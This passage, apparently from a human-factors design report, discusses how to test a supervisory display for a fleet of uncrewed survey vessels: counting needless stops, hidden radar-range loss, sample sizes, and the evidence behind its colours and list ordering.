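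Counting needless interventions prevents a display from passing the test just by making supervisors overly cautious. A supervisor who halts every vessel at the first sign of rain will avoid hitting fishing boats but will survey little seabed. To decide whether a command was needless, the experimenters can rerun the same situation without it and check whether the vessel still kept its distance.

At least one test should include a loss of radar range that the software does not detect. The new display could easily do worse than the plain one in that test, because a supervisor who has learned that hatching marks unobserved water may take a lack of hatching as proof that the radar is working, a reassurance the plain chart does not give. If the new display does do worse, the designers should add to the chart the time the vessel last checked its radar against a known object.

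If everyone works one shift with each display, about 34 supervisors are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in response times. This assumes that people who are quick with one display tend to be quick with the other (a correlation of 0.5). Testing the requirement on mode changes still takes at least 59 people who face one change each, so 25 more would work a single shift with the new display. The total would be 1,116 hours in the simulator.

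The team should decide before the test what it will do with a mixed result. For example, supervisors using the new display might find more faults but also stop twice as many vessels needlessly. The owner may accept that trade-off in a ferry lane and reject it in open water, but the choice is more honest if somebody writes it down before seeing the results.

### Which choices rest on evidence

The colours have the most direct support. Two visual search experiments by Friedrich favoured light grey for safe states, cyan for advisory ones, and yellow and red for danger. Wood (2026), in *Color-Coding*, had people supervise three drones and found that colour-coding improved situation awareness with or without letter-and-number identifiers, and reduced workload when paired with them. The workload result is a reason to label every colour on the fleet screen. Neither finding shows how well the colours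 work for an operator who has been watching grey rows for nine hours.

Experiments also support giving the operator reasons when they have a proposal to judge, and hiding detail when they are busy. This support is less direct because most of the experiments involved other machines and much shorter tasks.

Ordering the list by deadline makes sense if the deadlines are right, but people may not work well from such a list. Cummings and colleagues tested two versions of StarVis, a graphic that projects schedule problems for someone supervising several drones. People performed better and had higher situation awareness with a version designed for solving problems locally than with one that gave a more global view. A list that ranks all six vessels gives a global view, so the designers should also test a version in which each vessel keeps a fixed row and only its deadline changes.

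The hatching, the 20-minute checks, the handover procedure and the automatic stop are judgements too. An experimenter could easily test the hatching on its own by showing mariners charts with and without it and asking them where an undetected boat could be. The fleet's owner has to decide on the automatic stop by weighing lost survey time against the risk to fishing boats.

Evidence that each part works separately also does not show that the parts work together. A tone, a moving row and a change of colour may each attract attention when tested alone, but at 03:52 all three occur at once, while the supervisor is reading a question about a buoy.
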